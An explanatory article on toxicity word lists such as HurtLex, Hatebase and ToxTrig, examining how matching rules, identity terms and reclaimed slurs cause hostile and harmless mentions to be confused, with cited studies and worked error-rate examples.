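# Toxic-word lists and minority identity terms: why hostile and harmless mentions are hard to separate

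## Toxicity detection, word lists and identity terms

Toxicity detection is the automatic identification of hostile or abusive text, usually so that a website, a game or a research team can remove it, count it or pass it to a human moderator. The simplest method is to search the text for entries in a toxicity lexicon, a curated list of words or patterns treated as signs of abuse. Such a list is also called a word list, or a blocklist when a match removes the text. Identity terms, which are words that name social groups, such as "gay", "female" or "Muslim", are especially hard for these lists to handle because people use them to attack the groups, to describe them and to talk about themselves.

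### What counts as toxic

Researchers use "toxic" broadly. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) uses it as an umbrella term for hate speech, cyberbullying, misogyny and obscenity, among other things, and defines it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hate speech is narrower, because it must target a group, or a person as a member of one, on grounds such as race, religion or sexual orientation. It doesn't have to include swear words, so a politely worded post that calls for the expulsion of a religious minority is hate speech. Profanity means swear words and obscenities, whatever the speaker's purpose, so a driver who swears at a traffic jam is using profanity but not hate speech.

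Datasets define toxic language and hate speech differently. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, count hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment as toxic, and criticize some earlier work for treating every text with a swear word as toxic, even compliments. A widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets, which Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, separates hate speech from language that is merely offensive. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, merged the "abusive" and "hateful" labels in another collection into one toxic class of 32,000 tweets, though they acknowledged in a footnote that hate speech and toxic language do not perfectly align. A crude insult between strangers can therefore count as toxic in one dataset but not as hate speech in another. Balayn, Yang and colleagues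 (2021), in *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web*, reviewed 219 computer science papers and found that researchers often use the wrong term for the kind of language they study.

People disagree about what is toxic even when they share a definition. Atil and colleagues' student annotators went through three rounds of training and reached an agreement of 0.56 on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Earlier projects that they cite reached between 0.46 and 0.64. Any error rate for a word list therefore measures how often it differs from a particular group's judgement.

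### What a list does

Lexicon-based detection searches a post for entries on a word list and reports any match, regardless of the rest of the sentence. An entry can also be a pattern, so that one line covers both "Muslim" and "Muslims". Lists serve four purposes, and what happens after a match depends on the purpose.

The obvious use of a toxic-word list is to block content. IFTAS, a trust-and-safety organisation, suggests that applications use such lists to restrict posts or hold them for human review, and that sign-up pages use the lists to reject usernames.

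Researchers also use lists to decide which posts to collect. Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts, so they search for words likely to appear in it and label the results. *PejorativITy* (2024), a study of misogyny in Italian, collected 50 tweets for each of 24 words that have both an innocent and an insulting meaning. The 2017 Davidson tweets also came from a seed list of swear words and slurs. Balayn and colleagues object that this method teaches a model that abuse contains certain words, and leaves coded abuse out of the data.

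Language model developers apply word lists to training text, either to drop web pages that contain a listed word or to mark them as lower quality. This can remove harmless pages about minorities along with abusive ones.

The last use of word lists is to measure how much abuse a body of text contains, and of what kind, by counting matches. Bassignana, Basile and Patti (2018), in *Hurtlex*, ran their lexicon of hate words over 6,008 Italian tweets about immigrants and ethnic minorities. Words for crime and immoral behaviour were the most common, at 45%, compared with 7% for ethnic slurs. Human annotators had already graded the same tweets for hostility, and the words related to those grades in different ways, which a raw count of matches would not show. The word for "bastard" became more frequent as tweets became more offensive, while the words for "terrorism" and "thief" became much less frequent.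 The frequency of the identity term "zingaro" (gypsy) followed a parabola, which Bassignana and colleagues think is typical of apparently neutral words that some speakers use abusively.

### Where the older lists came from

The best known list comes from Shutterstock, a stock photography company that wanted to keep some of its billions of user-submitted keywords out of search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) gives the test its staff applied: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The staff admitted that the choice was subjective and invited the public to add words. The resulting list has 28 language files. A sexual or anatomical word can fail that test without being abusive, which matters when others use the list to detect abuse.

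The copyright notice on the Shutterstock list stops at 2020. It has a successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, whose compiler says the original is no longer maintained. The successor merges many lists from the web into more than 50,000 entries in 75 languages, nearly 13,000 of them English. The compiler recommends using hard-coded lists as one additional quality signal for filtering text, and cites the training collection RedPajama as an example. A separate file holds 51 doubtful words, under headings that include religion and sexual orientation.

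The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase* opened on 25 March 2013 as a store of words and phrases that might help researchers detect the early stages of genocide. Users recorded "sightings" of a term at a given location, and outside developers could connect their software to the data. According to Hatebase's *The Platform*, it came to cover more than 95 languages and 175 countries, with vocabulary on nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and class. The operators retired Hatebase in 2022, deleted its user data and withdrew support for the developers' interface, but left the website up as an archive.

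HurtLex began as a list of more than 1,000 "words to hurt" that the Italian linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance and racism. He sorted them into 17 categories, which cover not only slurs but also animals, plants, professions and the names of places and their inhabitants. Bassignana and colleagues turned the list into a database and translated it with the help of BabelNet, a multilingual network of word meanings. To do this, they had to separate the words' different senses. "Finocchio", for example, can mean fennel, a station on the Rome Metro or a slur for a gay man, and translating every sense would have added the station to lists of hate words.

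Experts therefore sorted the senses by hand. In a trial on 200 senses with three labels (offensive, neutral, not offensive), two experts agreed on 87.6%. The team then split the neutral label to separate words that insult only through metaphor from words such as "criminal" that are negative but not insults. Agreement between two other experts fell to 61%, and much of the disagreement was over whether a sense had any link to insult at all. HurtLex, which covers 53 languages, therefore has a conservative version made from the offensive senses and an inclusive version that adds the doubtful ones. On its code page, *HurtLex*, the project offers versions up to 1.2 and invites native speakers to submit corrections.

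Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words*, built a list of abusive words mostly automatically. They took 1,500 negative words from an existing sentiment dictionary, added 150 frequent terms of abuse, and had five people judge each one. A word counted as abusive if at least four of the five said so, and 551 did. The team then trained a classifier on these judgements, using features such as a word's dictionary definition, its emotional intensity and how often Twitter users wrote "called me a" in front of it. They ran the classifier on a much larger set of negative expressions from Wiktionary, which produced 2,989 abusive words. Because the method considers only negative words, it leaves out most plain identity terms, such as "Muslim". For the same reason, the list can't detect an attack that uses only neutral vocabulary.

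Researchers still draw on several of these lists. *PejorativITy* used Shutterstock's to help choose its 24 Italian words. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, November 2026) pooled nine lexicons, including Hatebase, HurtLex and the one from Wiegand and colleagues, and obtained 21,263 entries. Cleaning the list and requiring a structured Wiktionary entry for each word left 6,696 words. At least 2,503 of these, more than a third, have both a derogatory sense and a neutral one, as "snowflake" and "tart" do. The true share is probably higher, because the same step also discarded words that were very rare, very common or had more than 30 definitions.

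### Why people keep using them

Word lists are still used largely because they are cheap to run. The blog post *Negative words can be harmful* presents ToxTrig, a newer list that separates neutral group names, slurs and other contested group names, and general swear words. The post calls the use of word lists "fundamentally problematic" because toxicity depends on context, but it recommends a better list because lists are convenient and scale to collections of trillions of words. Running a large neural model over every document at that scale is expensive, while looking words up in a table costs almost nothing.

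Lists are also easy to inspect. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) points out that anyone can see which entry caused a match. A moderator can show that entry to the person whose post was removed, and an administrator can delete it if it was a mistake, neither of which is simple with a trained classifier.

A better argument for lists is that they transfer between datasets. A classifier trained on one website learns that site's topics along with its abuse. Balayn and colleagues cite a model whose F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy on a scale to 100, fell from 70 on its own test data to 21.1 on another dataset. Wiegand and colleagues found their lexicon useful in this situation, as one input to a classifier handling posts from an unfamiliar source. This supports using lists as evidence for a further judgement, but gives much less support for deleting whatever matches.

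Word lists also take more work than they seem to, because vocabulary changes. Wiegand and colleagues give the example of "remoaner", an insult that no earlier list could have included because it arose from Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Words can also become less insulting. Older lists still include "queer", although many speakers no longer treat it as an insult. Keeping a list current takes steady human work, which neither Shutterstock's list nor Hatebase now receives.

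### Counting the errors

*Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* says that a word list may be right about most of what it flags if it is not too broad. It also reports Davidson and colleagues' finding that annotators judged only a small percentage of list-matched tweets to be hate speech. To compare such claims, readers need to know what each proportion is a proportion of. The example that follows uses 100 invented posts, of which 20 are toxic.

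| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxic posts | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless posts | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that a system flags, here 12 of 80, or 15%. The false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it misses, 8 of 20, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, 12 of 24, or 50%.

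A word list's precision depends on how common toxic posts are, even when its false positive rate stays the same. If a list catches 12 of 20 toxic posts and wrongly flags 12 of 80 harmless ones, its false positive rate is 15% and its precision is 50%. If the same 20 toxic posts are mixed with 980 harmless ones and the list errs at the same rates, it still catches 12 toxic posts but flags 147 harmless ones, and its precision drops below 8%. On a site where most people behave well, a list with a tolerable false positive rate can be wrong nearly every time it flags something.

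An overall FPR can also hide which harmless posts are flagged most often. Suppose that "gay" is on the list and that 8 of the 12 harmless posts flagged in the table contain it. Because the list flags every post containing a listed word, regardless of context, the FPR for harmless posts that mention "gay" is 100%, compared with 15% overall. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues calculate the rate separately for tweets that contain identity terms.

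Taking "gay" off the list would cure those eight errors. It would also let through every attack on gay people in which "gay" was the only listed word. Consider two sentences about another group:

- "Muslims have no place in this town."
- "Muslims have no place to pray in this town."

The first sentence is hostile, and the second is a complaint about a missing mosque. Neither contains a slur or swear word, so a list without "Muslim" will ordinarily pass both. Every word of the first sentence also occurs in the second, so any list of single words that flags the attack must also flag the complaint.

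## How the ToxTrig lists are built and matched

ToxTrig, short for "toxicity triggers", divides its entries into three categories, so a match shows what kind of word the text contains. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues released the lists as a data file with their 2021 paper. Zhou and co-author Maarten Sap later turned the file into a small Python package, ToxicTrig, which Zhou promoted in a 2023 blog post.

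### One list in three parts

Most earlier studies of bias in toxicity detection relied on a simple list of "bad" words. Zhou and colleagues split their list by hand, according to whether a word has a profane or hateful meaning or merely appears often in hateful text. They also split it by whether a word refers to a minority group.

| Category | Label in the released file | Contents | Typical entries |
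|---|---|---|---|
| NOI, non-offensive minority identity mentions | harmless-minority | Descriptive names of minority groups | gay, female, Muslim |
| OI, possibly offensive minority identity mentions | offensive-minority-reference | Slurs, outdated objectifying terms, reclaimed slurs | queer, n\*gga |
| ONI, possibly offensive non-identity mentions | offensive-not-minority | Swear words tied to no group | f\*ck, sh\*t |

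The reasoning comes from pragmatics, the study of how an utterance's meaning depends on who says it, to whom and in what situation. People swear to show closeness to friends or to express strong feelings, so a swear word isn't always an insult. A reclaimed slur usually conveys less hostility when a member of the group says it, but a word list has no information about the speaker. That is why the names of OI and ONI both include "possibly".

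The released file drops the word "possibly" from the paper's "possibly offensive" categories. It labels OI terms "offensive-minority-reference", ONI terms "offensive-not-minority", and the non-offensive terms "harmless", so a programmer who works from the file alone sees firmer judgements than the paper makes. In a footnote, Zhou and colleagues call the categorization "in itself subjective". Disagreements among HurtLex's experts suggest that another team might well have categorized some terms differently.

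"Queer" could go in either list. Zhou and colleagues put it in OI as a reclaimed slur, although many people now use it simply to describe themselves. They put "gay" in NOI, although teenagers have long used it as a general insult. As a result, the identity word is labeled harmless in "I'm gay" but offensive in "I'm queer", even if both speakers are just describing themselves. Moving "queer" to NOI would fix that inconsistency, but the word would then also be labeled harmless when someone shouts it at a stranger. "Female" is also hard to place. The adjective in "female doctor" is neutral, but some people find the noun "females" demeaning, and objectifying terms belong in OI.

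ToxTrig also leaves out majority groups. The paper's first figure pairs "I identify as a black gay woman" with "I identify as a straight white man", and by the definitions above only the first sentence contains a trigger. The omission suits the 2021 study, which examined systems that often flag tweets for mentioning a minority but not for mentioning a majority. Researchers who want to compare the two kinds of tweet need another list for the majority terms.

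### From text to match

When a program compares a word list with a text, small choices in the program change the results. A published script shows how this works with ToxTrig. The script belongs to the project behind *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten large text collections used to train AI models. Rust Digger, a website that catalogues software, displays a copy of the script.

Before matching, programs usually even out differences in how people write a word. The audit script only ignores upper and lower case, so "gay", "Gay" and "GAY" all match the same entry. But a capital letter is often the only visible sign of a name, so a list that contains "dick" matches every mention of Dick Cheney. Trained systems can make this mistake too. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) put words from news programmes into template sentences and scored them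 with Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service. "Dick" was one of the words that pushed at least one sentence to a score of 0.5 or more.

Some lists also allow for variation in spelling. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched for abuse of chatbots with profanity patterns in which letters may repeat, so that a drawn-out swear word still matches. The audit script matches only the spellings that the ToxTrig file covers. It misses other spellings, including typos and words that people misspell on purpose to avoid a filter. Looser patterns catch more of these spellings, but they also catch more innocent words.

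The program must also identify where a word starts and stops. A plain search for the letters "ass" finds them in "class" and "passenger". Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after the English town whose name contains an obscenity. They usually fix it by adding a word-boundary marker to each end of an entry, so that it matches only as a whole word. The audit script does this for nearly every term.

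Boundary markers also cause errors because they depend on punctuation. A hyphen counts as the end of a word, so a list that contains "women" will match "anti-women", which people mostly use to criticize hostility towards women. ("Anti-women" was another of the words that set off Perspective in the news study.) But the entry "gay" doesn't match a hashtag such as "#gaypride", because no boundary separates "gay" from "pride".

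Whole-word matching also misses plurals and other inflected forms, unless the compiler lists them separately or writes a pattern, called a regular expression, that covers them. For example, the question mark in "muslims?" makes the final "s" optional. Zhou and colleagues detect NOI terms with 26 regular expressions, which can match more than 26 different words. A careless pattern matches too many words. One that accepts "gay" followed by any letters will find "gays" but also the surname "Gaynor".

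The audit script joins all the terms in a category into one long regular expression and adds a boundary marker at the end. In the copy on Rust Digger, the programmer left out a letter that Python needs to read this last marker correctly, so Python reads it as a backspace character. The last term in each of the three categories therefore matches only when a backspace character follows it, which almost never happens in ordinary text. Missing these three terms may make little difference to the totals, or a lot if one of them is a common word, and the error can't be detected from the totals alone.

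Even a perfect pattern matches only a string of letters, and many strings have several meanings. Besides "Dick", the news study lists "dirty", "garbage" and "rats" as ambiguous words that trigger Perspective. A classifier can at least use the rest of the sentence, whereas a list that contains "rats" will match every pest control report that uses the word. Identity terms have the same problem. A list that includes "black" to find mentions of Black people will also match "black coffee".

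In the last and simplest kind of failure, the word isn't on the list. Twenty-six expressions can't cover every minority, so a text about an omitted group gets no label. The list also misses slurs coined after it was compiled.

### From match to verdict

A program can record whether a text contains a listed word or count how many times listed words occur. Zhou and colleagues do both. They record presence to divide up their test set of 12,893 tweets, and find minority identity terms in 602 tweets (NOI, 4.7%) and 553 tweets (OI, 4.3%), and swear words (ONI) in 3,236 tweets (25.1%). In one of their attempts to reduce bias in a classifier, they count how often the trigger words occur in each tweet.

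The audit script counts both word matches and documents. It adds one to a category's total for every match, so an article that uses "Muslim" 40 times adds 40 to "harmless-minority". It also gives each document a single verdict, "profane" or "not profane", and adds one to that verdict's total. The script prints both kinds of total in one list, but dividing a category total by a verdict total doesn't give a meaningful percentage.

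A document is "profane" if it contains at least one OI or ONI term, and "not profane" otherwise. NOI terms never affect the verdict. Length doesn't either, except that the script skips documents of 100,000 characters or more. For example, a single swear word in the dialogue of a long short story makes the whole story "profane", but a polite essay in favour of expelling Muslims is "not profane" if it contains no OI or ONI terms.

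*What's In My Big Data?* reports that 0.01% to 16.6% of documents contain toxic language by the word-list method, depending on the collection, compared with 1% to 16.5% by a trained classifier. Under the script's rule, the word-list figures are the share of documents with at least one slur, contested group term or swear word. The two methods may have flagged different documents, even though the upper ends of their ranges are nearly the same.

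Zeng and colleagues tried to use more context in their matching. They searched about 1.5 million messages that people had sent to chatbots. Most of their seven patterns for identity hate require more than a group's name. One matches a verb such as "hate" or "despise" directly before the name, and another matches the name followed by "people are" and an insult. In messages of more than 800 characters, they accepted a match only within the first 400 or the last 200, because long messages often contain pasted stories or code. This rule removed 23% of the profanity matches.

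Precision was still poor. A language model checked samples of the matches and accepted 9 of 78 for profanity (11.5%) and 1 of 76 for identity hate (1.3%). One author rechecked 55 of the profanity matches without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it on 91%, accepting slightly more matches overall. The figures are low partly because a match counted as correct only if the user was being hostile to the chatbot in the user's own voice, so a racist remark about somebody else counted as an error. Precision for hate speech in general would probably be higher.

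But the same test also ruled out quotations, fiction, code and requests for translation, which would be errors in any search for hostile users. For example, one of the identity-hate patterns matches "master race", so it will match a pupil's question about Nazi ideology. Another pattern, as Zeng and colleagues print it, contains six slurs with an asterisk in place of a vowel. If they ran it in that form, it matched only the censored spellings and missed all six slurs wherever users had written them out in full.

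### Five sentences

The table below compares ToxTrig with a flat list, which has no categories. The flat list is invented and includes "gay", "queer" and "fucking". The first, second and fifth sentences come from Figure 1 of the 2021 paper, with a misspelling of "Hitler" corrected, and the other two are invented. The last column applies the rule from the audit script.

| Sentence | Toxic? | Flat list | ToxTrig category | Verdict from ToxTrig |
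|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I identify as a black gay woman." | No | Flagged | NOI | Not profane |
| "Fucking love this." | No | Flagged | ONI | Profane |
| "Our queer book club meets on Thursdays." | No | Flagged | OI | Profane |
| "Keep gay people out of our schools." | Yes | Flagged | NOI | Not profane |
| "Adolf Hitler is a great person." | Yes | Not flagged | None | Not profane |

If "profane" counts as toxic, each method classifies one of the five sentences correctly. The flat list gets the fourth right, but only because it flags every sentence containing "gay". ToxTrig gets the first right because NOI terms don't affect its verdict. These sentences are deliberately hard, so the scores don't estimate how often either method fails on ordinary text.

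The first sentence is a woman's description of herself and the fourth is a demand to exclude gay people, yet both have the category NOI. The category is correct in both cases because "gay" is a descriptive term in each. It identifies only the kind of word that caused the match, so someone has to read the sentence to judge whether it is hostile.

Removing "gay" from the flat list makes its results identical to ToxTrig's verdicts in all five rows, because a rule that flags OI and ONI terms and ignores NOI terms is itself a flat list of the OI and ONI entries. Anything ToxTrig adds to an ordinary list is in its categories, and a program that reports only "profane" or "not profane" discards the category information.

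### A measuring tool or a filter

In the blog post *Negative words can be harmful*, Zhou urges readers to replace the List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words, which began at Shutterstock, with ToxicTrig. Zhou's first main complaint about flat lists is that many contain terms no longer common online, which makes filters less effective. Zhou also objects that flat lists ignore culture and context, so they block some harmless text and let some harmful text through.

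Both complaints are fair, but ToxTrig only partly addresses them. Zhou's example of an outdated entry is "queer", which ToxTrig still lists under "offensive-minority-reference", and the audit script labels any document containing it "profane". Because "queer" and "f\*ck" are in separate categories, a user who disagrees can ignore matches in the "offensive-minority-reference" category, but would then also ignore every slur in it. ToxTrig also uses no more of the sentence's context than a flat list does.

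In the 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues use ToxTrig to measure bias in classifiers. They use the lists to find tweets that contain, say, an NOI term, then calculate the classifier's false positive rate on those tweets from existing human labels. Human annotators have already judged whether each tweet is hostile, so the lists are only used to group tweets by the terms they contain. A mistake in a list puts a few tweets in the wrong group, which makes the measurement less accurate.

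Moderation uses the list differently because no annotator has read a new post before it is filtered, so the match has to replace human judgement. Zhou's post nevertheless offers ToxicTrig as a better alternative for "content moderation and filtering systems", a few paragraphs after calling word lists "fundamentally problematic". The description on the package page is more cautious. *Toxic Triggers*, by Zhou and Sap, presents the package as a way to understand how offensive language affects marginalized groups and how people can detect and prevent it.

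The two statements in the post are compatible if "better" means only better than a flat list. The package's main function returns the trigger words it finds, sorted by category, and the user decides what to do with them. A moderator could hold posts with OI terms for human review, let ordinary swearing through and take no action on NOI terms. This would leave up a great many harmless posts that a list blocking "gay" would remove. But it would not catch "Keep gay people out of our schools", which needs some other method. If the moderator instead deleted every post with an OI or ONI term, the book club's announcement would be deleted along with the abuse.

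Despite Zhou's advice to abandon the older list, *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) used it to search for harmful material in the training data of Apertus, a Swiss language model. The paper also used Weaponized Words, a lexicon of slurs and other discriminatory language that covers more than 137 languages. Apertus is multilingual, whereas Zhou and colleagues developed ToxTrig for research on English tweets.

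## Hostile, neutral and in-group uses of the same word

A word list detects only that the word "gay" appears in a post, while a human reader can also consider the grammar of the sentence, the writer's identity, the intended audience and the conversation so far. Sometimes the sentence alone is enough to tell an attack from a harmless mention, but in other cases even a careful reader can't tell without knowing who is speaking to whom.

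### Seven uses and the evidence for each

Self-description is usually the easiest use to recognize. In "I'm a gay man and I teach maths", the speaker applies the group's name to himself and adds nothing hostile. The rest of the sentence still matters, because a speaker can identify with a group and then say something hostile about it, as in "I'm gay, and gay people shouldn't be allowed to adopt".

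News and teaching materials name groups to report facts about them, as in "The Nazis sent thousands of gay men to concentration camps." The sentence describes violence against a group, but its grammar makes clear who did what to whom, and textbook readers expect information. Context can also make factual statements hostile. Crime figures broken down by race are information in a government report, but they become an attack when someone posts them under a photograph of a Black family.

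In an attack by predicate, the hostility is in what the sentence says about the group. "Muslims are parasites" has the same structure as "Muslims are fasting this month", so a reader has to identify the subject and judge what is said about it. A programmer can write a pattern that matches a group's name followed by "are" and an insult, much as Zeng and colleagues did. But the pattern would miss "Muslims are having too many children", which contains no insulting word, and would wrongly flag "Nobody here believes that Muslims are parasites".

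Sometimes the group's name is the insult, as when a boy drops a ball and a teammate shouts "You're so gay." If the target is a thing ("this phone is so gay"), the word is clearly an insult, because a thing has no sexual orientation. If the target is a person, the same words could be abuse or a joke between gay friends, and a reader needs to know who the speakers are and what has just happened to tell which. Anderson and Lepore (2013), in *Slurring Words*, distinguish slurs, which target a whole class of people, from words such as "moron", which can target one person. The teammate's shout does both, since it mocks one boy by treating gay people as inferior.

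People also repeat hostile words to report or oppose them. In "My landlord said he 'won't rent to gays', so I reported him", the quotation marks and the verb "said" show that the view is the landlord's. Sarcastic counter-speech, a reply that mocks abuse to oppose it, often has no such markers, and then only the rest of the conversation shows which side the writer is on. A quoted slur can still offend. Zeman (2025), in *The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument*, describes how philosophers once thought that quotation marks stopped a slur from offending. Later experiments found that people rate a reported slur as less derogatory than a direct one but still offensive. A moderator looking for hostile writers should therefore leave a post alone if it quotes a slur only to report or oppose it, while one who wants to spare readers a painful word might hide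 it.

With reclaimed slurs, the speaker matters most. In the greeting "Happy Pride to all my fellow queers", the phrase "my fellow" suggests that the writer belongs to the group. The audience matters too, because a joke that friends enjoy may hurt a stranger who overhears it. Speakers with friendly intent aren't always members of the group. Summarizing work by the linguist Adam Croom, Stoyle (2013) describes young white hip-hop fans who use the n-word as a positive term without knowing its history.

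Homonyms are different words with the same spelling. "Tranny" is a slur for a transgender person and also short for a car's transmission. Grammar and topic usually show which one a writer means. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, used a large vocabulary of gender and sexuality to find references that human annotators had missed. The search found some real ones, such as "Nazi pansies", which none of the four annotators had connected with gay people. But it also picked out a comment that some politicians were "unfit to serve", because "serve" was in the vocabulary. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also count "Most liberals are white hon" as containing a transphobic slur, although "hon" in that sentence appears to be short for "honey".

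### Whether the offence lies in the word or in its use

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* divides theories of slurs into content theories and deflationary theories. Content theories hold that part of what a slur communicates is derogatory. Deflationary theories deny this and attribute the offence to something else.

Philosophers often use "boche", an old slur for Germans, as an example. On one content theory, "Franz is a boche" is true whenever "Franz is German" is true, but it also implies that Franz is cruel because he is German. Christopher Hom instead puts the derogation in the literal meaning. For Hom, a slur means roughly that people ought to suffer certain kinds of discrimination because of traits that a racist ideology attributes to their group. In his view, racist institutions determine that meaning, regardless of what the speaker intends.

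Two observations favour content theories. A speaker who says they love Italians but uses a slur for them still causes offence, so the speaker's attitude can't be the whole explanation. Slurs also still offend when negated. "Steve is not a bastard" insults nobody, but "Hans is not a boche" insults Germans, though not Hans.

Reclamation is harder for content theories to explain, because the same word can express solidarity when a member of the group says it. A content theorist can answer that the group has given the word a second meaning. Deflationists don't need a second meaning, because they can say that slurs offend only when society's ban on them applies or when listeners associate them with the sort of person who usually chooses them, and that neither reason applies in the same way among members of the group. But their view implies that "boche" and "German" mean the same thing, and someone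 who reports "Franz is a boche" as "He said that Franz is German" seems to have left something out.

Linguists have documented many uses of slurs besides hostile ones. Croom (2013), in *How to do things with slurs*, distinguishes typical derogatory uses, less typical derogatory uses and friendly uses within the group. Croom explains them by family resemblance, the idea that members of a category share overlapping features without all sharing any one of them, so a use can lack hostility and still be recognizable as a use of that slur. Technau (2018), in *Going beyond hate speech*, also includes comedy, youth slang, neutral mentions and uses by speakers who don't realize that a word is a slur. Technau treats hate speech as the central use of ethnic slurs but not the most common one, because people exchange these words more often with friends than with enemies.

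If a slur's hostility is part of its meaning, a list of slurs has a sound basis. The main exceptions are words that a group has reclaimed, which become another kind of homonym, with hostile and friendly senses that string matching can't separate. If the offence depends on use, listing a word shows only that hostile speakers often choose it, and how strongly a match suggests abuse depends on who uses the site. The same slur is strong evidence of abuse in an argument between strangers about immigration but weak evidence in a support group for gay men. If Technau's claim about friends also holds online, most matches for ethnic slurs are not hate speech.

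The word "possibly" in the name of ToxTrig's OI category fits the second view better. A list can also record how offensive each word is, which *The meaning and use of slurs* (Technau, 2016) treats as a separate part of a slur's meaning. Neither view justifies listing "gay" or "Muslim" as a sign of abuse. Friends and enemies of the groups both use these words. Their ordinary meanings are not derogatory, so the hostility of "Muslims are parasites" comes from "parasites".

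### The same words from a member and an outsider

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much people's judgement of a text depends on who wrote it. From 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people whose Twitter profiles gave non-binary pronouns, they picked tweets that used LGBTQ slurs in apparently harmless ways but that Detoxify, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic. They made 109 templates by replacing the slur in each tweet with a blank, then filled the blanks with eight slurs, ranging from "queer" to words that are still taboo.

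Six transgender and non-binary annotators rated the texts, two per text. They rated each text once assuming a member of the targeted group had written it and once assuming an outsider had. They judged 15.5% of the texts harmful if written by a member and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider.

The definition of harm the annotators used accounts for part of this gap. Nine of its criteria, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority, apply only to outsiders, while just two apply to everyone. The annotators still had to decide whether each use was pejorative. They were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted a slur, discussed it or objected to somebody else's use of it. When they judged a group member's text harmful, the writer had usually applied the slur to other people.

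Dorn and colleagues then tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models that newer ones have since replaced (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). Without information about the author, a model gives each text one score, which cannot match two such different sets of labels. On texts supposedly written by group members, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 18%, compared with about 15% for a program that flagged every one of those texts.

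A fairer test uses the 464 texts whose wording suggests that the writer belongs to the group, such as those from a template that makes a claim about a group and continues with "some of us". The three language models' precision on these texts was only 5% to 8%, in part because very few of the texts were harmful. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models do worst where the clues are clearest. However, the published figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless texts in this subset, compared with roughly 80% of those from group members overall. It may therefore have made some use of the clues, although an error rate of 60% is still far too high for a filter.

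Like word lists, the language models also scored sentences partly by which slur they contained. The slur used to fill the blank explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores when the prompt didn't mention the author, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

### Reclaimed slurs in three languages

Newer evidence comes from a shared task, a competition in which organizers score research teams' systems for the same problem on the same test data. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, collected 4,983 posts containing LGBTQ-related terms and asked whether each post used the term in a reclaimed way. Five native speakers judged each post, and the majority decided its label. Nineteen teams entered. The scores below are for systems that were given only the post's text. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed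 and other posts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Organizers' baseline | Best score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

A program that always answered "not reclaimed" would score about 0.48 in English, not far below the winning English system, which used the language model Claude 4.5 Haiku. The English labels are also unreliable. Agreement on them was 0.16, which is close to chance, and one of the organizers' examples of reclamation comes from somebody who uses "tranny" only when talking about cars.

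The high Italian scores may reflect word cues rather than an understanding of reclamation, because certain words in the test posts strongly predicted whether a post was reclaimed. Only five of the 456 posts containing "trans" were reclaimed, while every post containing "forcio", the slur "frocio" with two letters swapped, was reclaimed. *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) reports strong performance from a simple classifier based on words and short strings of characters. The organizers had also searched for reclaimed uses with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", and they warn that systems may have relied on such cues.

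The labels also don't separate attacks from neutral mentions, since "not reclaimed" covers both. In one Spanish post with that label, a man complains that people in a passing Pride parade shouted a slur at him. A system could therefore classify every post correctly without identifying which ones a moderator should remove.

Reclaimed uses made up less than a fifth of the MultiPRIDE posts in each language. This does not necessarily contradict Technau's claim that slurs are used more often between friends than between enemies. Technau wrote about ethnic slurs, while the MultiPRIDE posts are a selected sample of public messages, many of them containing ordinary terms such as "trans" and "gay". The share of reclaimed uses could be quite different in private conversation among friends.

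### Would knowing the speaker solve the problem?

A platform could try to identify the speaker and adjust its filter accordingly. Dorn and colleagues tested the most favourable version of this idea by telling the language models whether the author belonged to the targeted group. On members' texts, no model's F1 score exceeded 0.39. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more, and LLaMA 2 reached 0.53, but 60% of the texts it flagged were still harmless. People can't rely on membership alone either, since the annotators judged some members' texts harmful.

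Platforms often don't know who is speaking. In MultiPRIDE's second round, the Italian and Spanish systems also received each author's profile biography. More than half of the systems that entered both rounds did worse with the biography. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. One team blamed biographies such as "Music lover" and "Madrid", which reveal nothing relevant.

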